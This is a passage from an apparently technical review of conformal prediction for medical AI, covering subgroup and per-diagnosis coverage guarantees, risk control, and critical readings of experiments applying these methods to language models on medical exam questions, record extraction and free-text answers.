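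To find these numbers, the software minimises a penalty over the calibration cases. Let $d$ be a case's score minus its cut-off, so that $d$ is negative when the score is below. The penalty is

$$\max\{(1-\alpha)\,d,\; -\alpha\,d\}.$$

With α at 0.05, a score above its cut-off adds 19 times as much to the total penalty as a score the same distance below. The total is lowest when about 5% of scores are above their cut-offs, both overall and within every group. If more than 5% of older patients' scores were above, raising their cut-offs would reduce the total.

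The method also includes the new patient in the calculation. For each option, the software adds the score the patient would have if that option were correct, works out the cut-off again and keeps the option if its score is no higher. When the software tries the correct answer, the new patient is just another member of each group and is no more likely than the others to be above the cut-off. With a list of $K$ groups and continuous scores, this gives

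$$1-\alpha\le P(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G)\le 1-\alpha+\frac{K}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)}$$

for every group $G$ on the list. With 11 groups and 9,999 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of patients is between 95% and 96.1%. For a group of 1%, the upper limit exceeds 100% and so tells the developer nothing. Coverage is still at least 95%, but the sets may be much larger than they need to be.

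The same theorem applies to some changes in the mix of patients. The developer chooses a class of possible shifts, such as more older patients or more patients from poor areas, and the guarantee holds for all of them. It assumes that patients with a given record have the same chance of each diagnosis as before. The guarantee would therefore hold at a hospital with an older population, but not during an epidemic that changed the likely cause of a cough. For very broad classes of shift, exact coverage is impossible, so the method instead estimates how far coverage will be from the target.

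Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on data about violent crime in American communities, using 650 calibration cases, a 90% target and 200 random divisions of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% only on average. The new method also reached 90% when they weighted the communities by the share of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. They did not require exact coverage by age or income, and the method's estimates showed that coverage was below 90% for older communities and above 90% for richer ones.

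The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that coverage after a single calibration stayed close to the target, but they did not prove that it always would. A company would have to test each group on fresh cases to claim, with 95% confidence, 95% coverage in that group.

### Diagnoses that must not be missed

Guaranteeing coverage within groups based on age or sex does not protect patients with a rare and dangerous disease, because nobody knows who they are until they are diagnosed. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that reads CT scans of the head and has 90% coverage, yet lists only common and fairly harmless findings, such as concussion, and never bleeding inside the skull. In the chest pain example, if one patient in 50 has an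 embolism, a system that never listed embolism could still have 98% coverage.

Real models also have uneven coverage across answers. Ding and colleagues applied ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs.

Answer-conditional coverage deals with this directly, and regulators already know it as sensitivity. If a set that contains "embolism" counts as a positive test, coverage among patients who have an embolism is the test's sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of patients without an embolism whose sets leave it out. A company should report both, as with any diagnostic test.

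Like sensitivity, answer-conditional coverage doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so a developer can gather confirmed cases from several hospitals' records. This is easier than recruiting consecutive chest pain patients, about 14,950 of whom would be needed to find 299 embolisms. The confirmed cases still have to resemble the embolisms that doctors will see, including the ones that are easy to overlook.

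A doctor looking at a set that omits embolism instead needs to know how likely this patient is to have one anyway. Suppose sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 60%. In a clinic where 2% of patients have an embolism, about one in 589 patients whose sets omit it will have one. In a clinic where 20% do, about one in 49 will, although the guarantee is the same.

The developer can achieve answer-conditional coverage by computing a separate cut-off for each answer from the cases where that answer was correct. Vovk tried this on 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration and a target miss rate of 5%. With a single cut-off, the system missed the correct label for 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of genuine email, on average over eight random divisions of the data. With separate cut-offs, the figures were 5.2% and 5.1%. The share of sets containing both labels rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%.

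Medicine has many more possible answers, and some of them have far fewer cases. At a 95% target, a diagnosis with fewer than 19 calibration cases has an infinite cut-off, so every patient's set will include it. With a few more cases, the cut-off is finite but varies a lot between calibration samples. Ding and colleagues calculate that at a 90% target, a diagnosis with ten calibration cases will have coverage below 80% in about 11% of calibrations.

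One solution is to pool diagnoses whose scores have similar distributions and compute one cut-off for each pool. On four image collections with between 100 and 1,000 classes, this usually gave more even coverage than either a single cut-off or one per class. But the guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, and to a particular diagnosis only if all the diagnoses in the pool have the same distribution of scores. Diagnoses too rare to pool get the cut-off for all cases combined, so the rarest diseases have the weakest protection, which is a serious drawback if they are also the most dangerous.

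### Weighting errors by severity

Ordinary conformal prediction counts a missed embolism and a missed muscle strain as the same error. Risk control is an extension that bounds an average loss instead of a miss rate, so the developer can give worse errors a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the link by describing the usual cut-off as the smallest one that keeps the estimated error within a limit. For a general loss, the rule is to choose the smallest cut-off $\lambda$ for which

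$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\right)\le\alpha,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$ and $B$ is the largest possible loss. In effect, the rule assumes that the new patient will suffer the worst outcome. The loss must not increase as the sets grow. If every miss has a loss of one, 999 cases and an α of 0.10 allow 99 misses, which gives the familiar cut-off at the 900th score.

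Now suppose a missed embolism has a loss of ten and any other miss a loss of one. With the same α, the total loss over the 999 cases can be at most 90. The system could miss 90 muscle strains, or five embolisms and 40 muscle strains, or nine embolisms and nothing else. About 20 of the 999 patients would have an embolism, so a weighted average can still hide a sensitivity for embolism of only 55%.

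Separate limits avoid this problem. Vovk's method allows a different limit on the miss rate for each diagnosis, such as 1% for embolism and 10% for muscle strain. This is closer than weighting to the FDA's rule for glucose monitors, and a regulator doesn't have to decide how many missed strains are as bad as one missed embolism. Weighting is more useful when the dangerous diagnoses are too rare to calibrate separately, provided the company also reports how often each one was missed.

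### The dispute over personalised uncertainty

Some medical researchers present conformal prediction as a way to measure uncertainty for each patient. In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that a tool that is accurate on average can't reliably answer a patient who asks "Are you sure?" They say conformal prediction turns a rough, population-level idea of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

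Banerji and colleagues give the example of a patient with a headache. An ordinary model might give migraine a 95% probability, and that number could be wrong. A conformal system would give the doctor a list of diagnoses, guaranteed to contain the true one at a level the doctor chooses. They write that the list will be long if the model is unsure or overconfident.

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) uses this commentary to illustrate the first of four common misconceptions. Using information about an individual to build the set doesn't mean the set has a 95% chance of containing the correct answer for that individual. The impossibility theorems rule out such a guarantee without added assumptions.

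Hullman is right about this, and the headache example shows why it matters. If a model is overconfident about patients in general, calibration will lengthen everyone's list. But if it is overconfident only about patients with an unusual kind of headache, their lists will be short and often wrong. A doctor who took a short list as reassurance about a particular patient would then be misled in the cases where a warning was most needed.

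Hullman describes two other misconceptions about changes in the data. The nonconformity score rates candidate answers, but some papers describe it as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect a distribution shift. A model can be confident about a patient unlike any it has seen. Hullman also notes that even with the method of Gibbs and colleagues, someone has to choose which shifts to guard against, although other papers suggest that newer methods handle shifts without further assumptions.

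Some papers test the simplest form of split conformal prediction, find poor coverage in subgroups or after a shift, and wrongly conclude that conformal prediction is unreliable for medicine. Hullman objects that this ignores methods designed for groups, for individual answers and for certain shifts. The objection is fair, but those methods help only patients in groups that someone has identified and collected enough data on. It is also still fair to criticise a product that uses the simplest method.

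The four researchers who wrote the commentary have since accepted the main point. In 2025 they co-wrote a longer article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) says that the sets are specific to each individual but the guarantee is "only marginal". It lists guarantees for individuals among eight grand challenges for the field and acknowledges that exact guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

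A doctor can still give the patient an honest answer if the company has measured coverage for similar patients. The doctor might say that among people over 75 with chest pain, this system's lists include the right diagnosis at least 95% of the time. Patients may find that less comforting than a personal probability, but an auditor can check it.

### Skin lesions by patient group

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) uses prediction sets to examine fairness in skin lesion diagnosis. Its classifiers were built on Google's Derm Foundation, a model trained on skin images. The ISIC 2019 collection supplied 23,254 usable images, mostly of white patients, in eight diagnostic classes. A collection from the Asan Medical Centre in South Korea had 12,209 images of Asian patients in 12 classes. The target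 coverage was 80%.

The classifiers' top answers were right for 70.3% of the ISIC test images and 68.8% of the Asan ones. For the ISIC images, most sets contained one or two diagnoses, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues plotted set size by sex, age and body location. They also report how often the true diagnosis was among the two most probable in the set. For the ISIC images, this was between 80% and 100% of the time for every diagnosis in each of three age bands. For the Asan images, it was roughly 70% to 90%.

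They report that overall coverage matched the target, but the text gives no coverage figure for men, women or any age band. Set size can't replace those figures, because small sets in one group may mean that the model diagnoses those patients well or that it is confidently wrong about them.

The top-two figures come closer to measuring coverage, because a diagnosis among the top two in a set is in the set. Taken literally, they mean that coverage was at least 80% for every diagnosis in every age band. But then overall coverage could match an 80% target only if nearly all of these figures were close to 80%. The measure may instead have counted the two most likely diagnoses whether or not they were in the set.

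Some of the groups are also very small. The test set had about 48 images of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, or an average of 16 per age band. Even if all 16 sets were correct, that would show only that coverage was above 83%, with 95% confidence.

The comparison by ethnicity is even weaker. The two collections came from different hospitals, used different lists of diagnoses and had separate calibration sets, so any difference between them could have several causes. The Asan data also lack age and sex, so patients within that collection can't be compared by either.

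Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe conformal prediction as giving "an uncertainty score for each individual", although Chakraborti had helped write the more careful account published earlier that year. One of their own examples shows the danger of that description. For a dermatofibroma, the system listed three diagnoses with probabilities adding up to 97%, none of them correct.

### Who should choose the groups

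Gibbs and colleagues leave the choice of groups to the practitioner, which for a commercial product is the company. The company has reasons to prefer large groups, because data on them are cheap to collect, and groups for which its system already performs well. It can also hide a problem by defining a group too broadly. For example, poor coverage for people over 85 may not show up in the average for everyone over 60.

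The regulator should therefore set a minimum list of groups for each intended use, as the FDA has proposed to do with skin tone for pulse oximeters. Emergency physicians know better than statisticians which causes of chest pain doctors must not miss, and patient organisations may know of groups that doctors tend to misdiagnose. The list has to be short, given the burden of 20 groups, and everyone should agree on it before the company sees any audit results.

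Companies should be free to add groups, and searching their development data is a good way to find them. They can use the estimates that revealed low coverage in older communities, among other tools. But a search also produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 100 groups of 100 patients, and true coverage is 95% in every group, about three groups will appear to have coverage of 90% or less. A group found this way needs to be tested on fresh cases before the regulator acts on it.

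A developer can't calibrate a separate cut-off for a group whose members the software can't recognise. A typed question about chest pain, for example, seldom mentions the writer's ethnicity or first language. An auditor who collects that information separately can still measure coverage in each group. If coverage is too low, the developer would have to improve the model, use a more cautious cut-off for everyone or ask for the missing information before answering.

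## Experiments on medical exam questions and record extraction

Conformal prediction for language models is easiest to test on multiple-choice exams. It is nearly as easy to test on fact extraction from medical records, since someone can mark each extracted item right or wrong. Reported coverage on these tasks is mostly close to the target, but the prediction sets are often too large to help a doctor.

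### The first experiment

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, ran what they believed was the first experiment of this kind. They tested LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. Their score was one minus the model's probability for the correct option, averaged over ten prompts. For each subject, they calibrated on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half, repeating this 100 times.

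Average coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects. But the sets for anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine contained an average of 3.2 to 3.4 of the four options. Random sets with 90% coverage would average 3.6, so the model had ruled out very little. Even with an 80% target, the medical sets averaged 2.7 to 2.9 options.

Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another, which breaks exchangeability. When the cut-off was set on high school computer science questions, coverage on business ethics fell to about 83%. It fell less between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. All the questions came from the same collection and had the same format, so coverage could easily fall more in a move from exam questions to doctors' notes.

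### A score built from repeated answers

Some companies do not release their models' probabilities. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by asking the model the same question 20 times and counting how often it gives each answer. If the model picks pulmonary embolism 13 times, collapsed lung five times and pneumonia twice, the estimated probabilities are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The nonconformity score is again one minus the probability, so an option the model never picks has a score of 1.

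This score is coarse, because 20 answers are too few to distinguish an unlikely option from an impossible one. If, for more than about 10% of the calibration questions, none of the model's 20 answers is the correct option, the cut-off for 90% coverage is 1, and every set has to include every option.

Ke and colleagues tested four small models, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen2.5, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used 2,000 questions each from MMLU, MedMCQA (based on medical entrance exams) and MedQA (based on licensing exams). On MedQA, with a 90% target, every set from every model contained all four options. The two Qwen models still listed all four at a 50% target. The best result was an average of 2.4 options, from the larger Llama model on MMLU.

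The coverage results are hard to interpret. On MedMCQA, with an allowed miss rate of 10%, the smaller Llama model missed 14% and the larger one between 13% and 20%, depending on how Ke and colleagues split the data. Chance would almost never produce a 20% miss rate with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test questions. Another table gives the larger model's average set size on MedMCQA as 4.00 at the same target, and a set with all four options can't miss the correct answer. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run. The researchers also describe the split in two ways, as half and half and as one to ten, and don't say how many random splits they used. They nevertheless conclude that the method "consistently achieved user-specified miscoverage rates".

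Ke and colleagues also compared the counts with the models' own probabilities by checking how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. On this measure, 50% is no better than chance. For the larger Qwen model on MMLU, probabilities scored 78% and counts scored 62%, though most of the other gaps were smaller. They recommend using the model's probabilities where available, and their results support that.

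### Missing facts and the option to abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* covers stronger models, including GPT-4.1, on 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. The researchers calibrated on 30% of the questions and tested on the rest, in a single split with a target of 90%. With the simpler score, GPT-4.1's sets averaged 1.9 of the five options on MedQA and 2.4 options on AMBOSS. With the cumulative score, the MedQA average was 4.5, too close to the full five options to be useful.

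The paper reports set sizes but not the coverage achieved, which is a serious omission. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode off, the average set on AMBOSS contained exactly one option, but the model's top answer was right on only 17% of questions. If each set contained the top answer, coverage was 17% instead of 90%. Something probably went wrong in that run, and a coverage column would have revealed it.

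The researchers also made the questions harder by having a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, identify the fact that mattered most for each answer and rewrite the question without it. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MedQA fell from 82% to 69%, and its sets grew from 1.9 to 2.7 options on average. Larger sets are the right response to missing information, but the researchers appear to have computed a new cut-off for each version of the questions. A hospital system with a cut-off based on complete case descriptions would still use that cut-off when a doctor typed in an incomplete one.

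In another version, each question had an extra option to abstain. GPT-4.1 never chose it, even when the key fact was missing. Human reviewers checked a small sample of answers from the Qwen models and thought abstention was appropriate for 38 of 49 altered questions, but the models abstained on only five of those 38. Coverage would not reveal this problem, because the answer key for an altered question still contains the original answer. A lucky guess therefore counts as a success even when a doctor would have asked for more information.

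The researchers inferred from larger prediction sets that offering the option to abstain made most models more uncertain. Some of that growth comes from having another option. For Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, the average set grew from 2.3 of five options to 2.7 of six, about the same share.

### Good coverage from weak models

The most thorough coverage test is in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026). Mariya tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-focused Jais, on 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. She used one minus the probability as the score, with and without a correction for overconfidence, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. For targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all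 24 combinations.

The models had low accuracy, but coverage did not suffer because the prediction sets grew to compensate. Qwen answered 56% of the English questions correctly, and Jais answered 31% of the Arabic ones, where guessing would give 24%. Jais chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, although C was correct for only 24%. With a 90% coverage target and the correction for overconfidence, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. Jais's sets contained 86% in English and 89% in Arabic, only slightly less than the 90% that random selection would need.

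Coverage was also uneven. When Qwen's set contained a single option, that option was correct for 87% of the English questions and 78% of the Arabic ones. Across subjects, coverage ranged from 78% (surgery in Arabic) to 96%. Mariya calls the figures by subject exploratory because some subjects had few questions, and states that the study "is not clinical validation".

The averages over 100 splits also look steadier than the result a company would get from one split. Mariya resampled the English questions to estimate the spread for a single split, and 95% of the results for Qwen fell between 86.0% and 93.5%.

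### Extracting facts from records

In record extraction, a model reads a document and lists items such as side effects or findings on a scan. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, use conformal prediction to decide which items the software accepts and which it flags for a person to check. They compute each item's confidence from the model's probabilities for its words. Coverage here means the share of correct items that the software accepts.

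GPT-4.1 extracted items from 1,000 FDA drug labels, and another language model judged 97.7% of these items correct. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick also extracted findings from 100 chest X-ray reports, and these findings were compared with physicians' annotations. For each category of item, 70% of the items were used for calibration and 30% for testing, with a target of 90%. The paper mentions no repeated splits.

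GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, while both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports. Shrestha and Kim give a cut-off of about 0.06 for the labels and minimum confidences of 0.75 to more than 0.999 for the X-ray reports. It is unclear whether the 0.06 is a confidence or a nonconformity score, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. But the cut-offs also differed between models on the same reports. For findings that a report ruled out, the minimum confidence was 0.78 for GPT-4.1 and more than 0.999 for Llama. A company could not safely reuse a cut-off after changing the model or the type of document.

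According to the preprint's abstract, the method achieves the target coverage of more than 90% on both kinds of document. The results for the drug labels ranged from 88.5% to 90.8%, so at least one section was below the target. In the abstract of the published chapter (July 2026), Shrestha and Kim instead describe coverage as "close to" the target. This is more accurate, because coverage on a single split will often be slightly below 90%. The difference would matter to a regulator that had set 90% as a minimum.

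The guarantee of accepting at least 90% of the correct items is also easy to misread as a guarantee that 90% of the accepted items are correct. Only 30.5% of the findings that GPT-4.1 labelled as uncertain were correct, and the software flagged 13.4% of items in this category. Even if every flagged item was wrong, only about 35% of the accepted ones would be correct.

A longer version of the preprint deals with this by limiting the share of accepted items that are wrong, which is a form of risk control. To keep that share to 10% on the X-ray reports, the software had to reject 59% of GPT-4.1's items and 20% of Llama's. Neither model could meet a limit of 5%. This guarantee is much closer to what a hospital would want, but it requires far more human review.

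### What a random split can test

All five experiments had a main target of 90% or reported results for one:

| Experiment | Coverage achieved | Average set size | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | At least 90% in every subject | 3.2 to 3.4 of 4 options in medical subjects | 100 |
| Ke and colleagues | On MedMCQA, 80% to 87% for Llama and 100% for Qwen | 2.4 to 4.0 of 4 options | Not stated |
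| *Knowing When to Abstain*, GPT-4.1 on MedQA | Not reported | 1.9 or 4.5 of 5 options, depending on the score | 1 |
| Mariya | 90.0% to 90.5% | 63% to 89% of the options | 100 |
| Shrestha and Kim, drug labels | 88.5% to 90.8% | Does not apply | No repeats mentioned |

Randomly splitting a benchmark into calibration and test questions makes them exchangeable, as the theorem requires. A result near the target therefore shows that this assumption holds in that experiment and that the code works. The strange miss rates in Ke and colleagues' tables and the one-option sets in *Knowing When to Abstain* are reasons to check both.

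The near-perfect results are no evidence about patients' questions, which the benchmark did not include. Averaging over 100 splits doesn't help, because every split reuses the same exam questions. Kumar and colleagues' test across subjects is more informative for a regulator than all of these results, because it is the only one in which the new questions came from a different source than the calibration set.

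### Questions the model has already seen

The text used to train language models may include exam questions and their answers, which can make a coverage figure misleading even if the benchmark result is accurate. Suppose a model has memorised half of a benchmark's questions and answers those correctly with near certainty. With a target of 90%, the misses are 10% of all questions and all fall in the unseen half, so the miss rate there is 20%. A random split puts the same mix of memorised and new questions in the calibration and test sets, so the benchmark shows 90% coverage, while patients with new questions get 80%.

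Direct evidence of this problem is limited. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on MedQA and MedMCQA, reports finding and removing nine questions, out of several thousand, that appeared in both its training and its test data. Such a search cannot detect overlap with the text on which companies trained their models, because the researchers do not have that text.

Another way to check for memorisation is to compare scores on old and recent exams. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models in October 2026 on 172 rheumatology questions from the Spanish exam for entry to specialist training. Thirty of the questions came from the three latest exams. On these, three of the models scored within four percentage points of their scores on older questions, and a fourth scored three to nine points lower. OpenAI's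 GPT-6 Sol answered all 30 correctly. Memorisation of old exams is therefore unlikely to explain most of these scores, but 30 questions are too few to detect a small effect, and the recent exams may also have been in the training data.

*None of the Others* (2025) uses a more demanding test. It replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", so a model has to reject all the remaining options and can't succeed by recognising a familiar phrase. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, merely adding an option to abstain reduced GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on MedQA from 54% to 41%, although the model never chose it. The full GPT-4.1 lost only two points. A developer who changes the list of options should therefore recalibrate, at least with a weaker model.

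A model can also choose the right option for bad reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examines the reasons that open models gave for rejecting the other options on the Spanish exam. Qwen3-8B rejected at least one option for a wrong reason in 38% of its correct answers, compared with 13% for Gemma-3-27B. These rates are somewhat inflated because the model that graded the reasons misread some of them. The models were no less confident in the correct answers with wrong reasons than in their other correct answers, so no one could have detected the wrong reasons from the size of the prediction set.

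### Wrong answer keys

Coverage measured on a benchmark depends on the accuracy of the reference standard, which is usually the answer key. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a recheck of MedQA by US physicians. Each physician answered a question, then saw the official answer and could reconsider. The researchers treated the key as wrong if physicians still rejected the official answer, and they also looked for ambiguous questions and missing information.

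Medical students did a similar check for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) and removed faulty questions from several benchmarks, including MedQA. For one question from another collection, the answer key wrongly listed the ninth cranial nerve instead of the fifth as the one associated with chewing.

A few wrong answers in the key can determine the cut-off for a strong model, but they hardly affect it for a weak model, whose own errors far outnumber them. Suppose a model answers every question correctly and with near certainty, but 6% of the answers in the key are wrong. To reach 95% coverage as measured by this key, the cut-off has to admit some options that the model correctly treats as almost impossible. Wrong options can then enter the sets for other questions too. If the model learned from the same faulty key, coverage instead looks better than it is.

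GPT-6 Sol disagreed with the Spanish answer key on only one of the 172 questions, a 2011–2012 exam question about preventing hip fractures. Four other models also disagreed with the key on that question. All five models may be wrong, or the key may be faulty or out of date.

### What the sets add when a model passes the exam

GPT-6 Sol answered 171 questions correctly, an accuracy of 99.4%, so its single answers already exceed the usual coverage targets. Conformal prediction at 95% would make this model worse, because the software would bring coverage down to the target by returning an empty set for some questions that the model answers correctly. A developer could put the top answer back into every empty set, but that would produce little more than the model's ordinary answers.

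A target of 99% would make more sense, but with 172 calibration questions the cut-off would be the largest score, which almost certainly belongs to the hip fracture question. One disputed entry in the answer key would then determine the size of every set. For a target of 99.5%, the required rank would be higher than the number of scores, and the developer would need at least 199 questions.

*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) proposes another use for prediction sets, which is to ask the model the question again with only the options in its set. This might help a weaker model, although the second answer can't be right if the set left out the correct option. GPT-6 Sol has almost nothing to gain from this on exam questions.

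Harder cases leave much more room for improvement. Madrid-García and colleagues also used 70 written descriptions of patients, most from published reports of rare or easily confused diseases. Each came with five to 18 candidate diagnoses that AI systems had proposed in an earlier study. In the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was on the list, GPT-6 Sol chose it 76.9% of the time. A set of two or three diagnoses might contain the correct one considerably more often, but Madrid-García and colleagues did not compute prediction sets.

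They did test several decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of text. Such models could make conformal prediction easier to use, since Shrestha and Kim note that the GPT-5 family and Claude Opus 4.6 do not expose the probabilities their method needs. But the same probability did not imply the same accuracy on both tasks. When a decision model called Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90, it was right 98.5% of the time on the exam questions and 84.6% of the time on the patient descriptions. The second figure comes from only 13 cases, but it is a reason not to use a cut-off set on exam questions for diagnosis.

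In the other 18 cases, the correct diagnosis was not on the list. Even returning every candidate for every patient would therefore have covered only 52 of the 70 cases, or 74%. Exam writers make sure the correct answer is among the options, but nobody can do that for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

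## Experiments on free-text medical answers

Coverage is harder to guarantee for free-text answers than for exam options because nobody can list every possible paragraph, many wordings can be right, and one paragraph can mix true and false claims. Models also do worse without options. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which medical performance fell by 39% when researchers made multiple-choice questions open-ended.

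Researchers have tried three methods, each with a different guarantee: returning several answers, deleting doubtful claims from one answer, and answering only when the model seems reliable.

### Returning several answers

In 2023, Quach and colleagues proposed building a prediction set by sampling. The software draws answers from the model one at a time and stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a cut-off. The developer uses a calibration set to choose a cut-off at which, for example, 90% of sets contain at least one acceptable answer. For the chest pain question, the set might contain one paragraph suggesting a clot in the lung and another suggesting a collapsed lung.

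The method fails when the model never produces an acceptable answer, because there is no full list of options to fall back on. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, point out that a developer may want 90% coverage from a model that finds the right answer within a few attempts only 60% to 70% of the time.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate the lowest miss rate a developer can promise. They draw a fixed number of answers to each of $n$ calibration questions and set $l_i=1$ if none of the answers to question $i$ is acceptable, and $l_i=0$ otherwise. The lowest achievable miss rate is then about

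$$\alpha_l=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}l_i.$$

Suppose the model fails completely on 120 of 999 calibration questions. The floor is 12%, so the developer can promise 85% coverage but not 90%. (Strictly, the calibration rule counts the new question as one more failure, which makes the floor 12.1%.)

Li and colleagues drew 20 answers per question from five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their six question collections included MedQA and MedMCQA, with the options removed. Coverage typically fell short when the target miss rate was below the floor, and otherwise met the target or came close. Drawing more answers lowered the floor, but by less and less.

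The main test of correctness in these experiments was whether a sentence-similarity score between the model's answer and the reference answer reached 0.7. This is a weak test for medicine because "hypokalaemia" (too little potassium) and "hyperkalaemia" (too much) look alike but call for opposite treatment, and an answer that confuses them might still reach 0.7.

Noorani and colleagues instead add an "everything else" entry to the set when the right answer may not have appeared yet. They estimate that chance with the Good–Turing method, which in its simplest form divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of draws. If 20 draws give embolism 12 times, pneumonia five times and three other diagnoses once each, the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. If all 20 draws give the same wrong answer, the estimate is zero. Calibration on labelled questions makes up for such errors on average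 by adding the extra entry more often.

Allowing sets to include "everything else" makes any coverage target possible, but the sets that include it are almost uninformative. If 20 draws include the right answer for 70% of questions, a 90% target requires "everything else" in at least 20% of the sets. The share would be higher in practice, because the software can't identify exactly which questions have no right answer among the draws. In tests on three collections of open-ended tasks, Noorani and colleagues' method produced far fewer of these sets than earlier methods.

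Free-text lists also need a length limit, because long lists can get credit too easily. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 roughly the first 40 words of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of ten diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases, but its first choice was correct in only 12%.

### Deleting doubtful claims

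Mohri and Hashimoto introduced claim filtering in 2024. Their method starts with one answer and removes claims so that the remaining ones are all true in a chosen share of answers. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the steps. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and the software gives each claim a confidence score. A grader then marks every claim true or false against a reference answer.

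For each calibration answer, the developer records the highest confidence given to any false claim, or zero if there were none. With 999 answers and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 900th smallest of these values. The software then deletes every claim in a new answer whose confidence is at or below the cut-off. The edited answer still contains a false claim only if the highest confidence given to any of its false claims was above the cut-off. By the usual argument about ranks, this happens at most 10% of the time.

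The confidence score is often based on how consistently the model repeats a claim. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), Mohri and Hashimoto compare each claim with other answers the model gives to the same question. In the invented example below, someone asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. Each claim's confidence is the share of 20 new answers that make the same claim, and the cut-off is 0.80.

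| Claim | True? | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain and swelling | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| The usual dose is 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |
| Take no more than 1,200 mg a day without medical advice | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| Ask a doctor first if you take blood thinners, because ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding | Yes | 0.75 | No |
| Taking it with food prevents stomach ulcers | No | 0.60 | No |

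The filter removed the false claim about food, and everything left is true, so the answer counts as a success. But it also removed the warning about blood thinners. A reader who takes warfarin now gets an accurate dose without that warning, so the original answer was safer for them despite its mistake about food.

The warning scored low because the model left it out of five of its 20 fresh answers, although none contradicted it. Repetition measures how often a model mentions something, and a model may mention the dose every time but the exceptions only sometimes. A cut-off of 0.60 would have removed the false claim without deleting the warning. The cut-off was higher because of other questions, on which the model was confidently wrong.

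### Harm from what is missing

Omissions are a large part of the danger in medical answers even before any filtering. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) used real requests for advice that physicians had sent to specialists. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises the results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up sources. These systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Claim filtering can't restore recommendations that a system never made, and it may add further omissions.

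*IatroBench* (2026) reports average omission scores of 0.79 to 2.28 for six models, where a higher score means more harm. Scores for harmful statements were below 0.5 for four models and about 0.6 for the other two. A version of Anthropic's Opus did the scoring, and Opus received the lowest omission score, so the ranking needs an independent check.

Patients have no way of noticing what a medical answer leaves out, though they can look up a false statement. Automatic graders have so far been little help in finding omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could tell complete answers to patients from incomplete ones. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all answers. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an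 answer was incomplete, they sometimes identified different omissions. In one case, the clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of any mention of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

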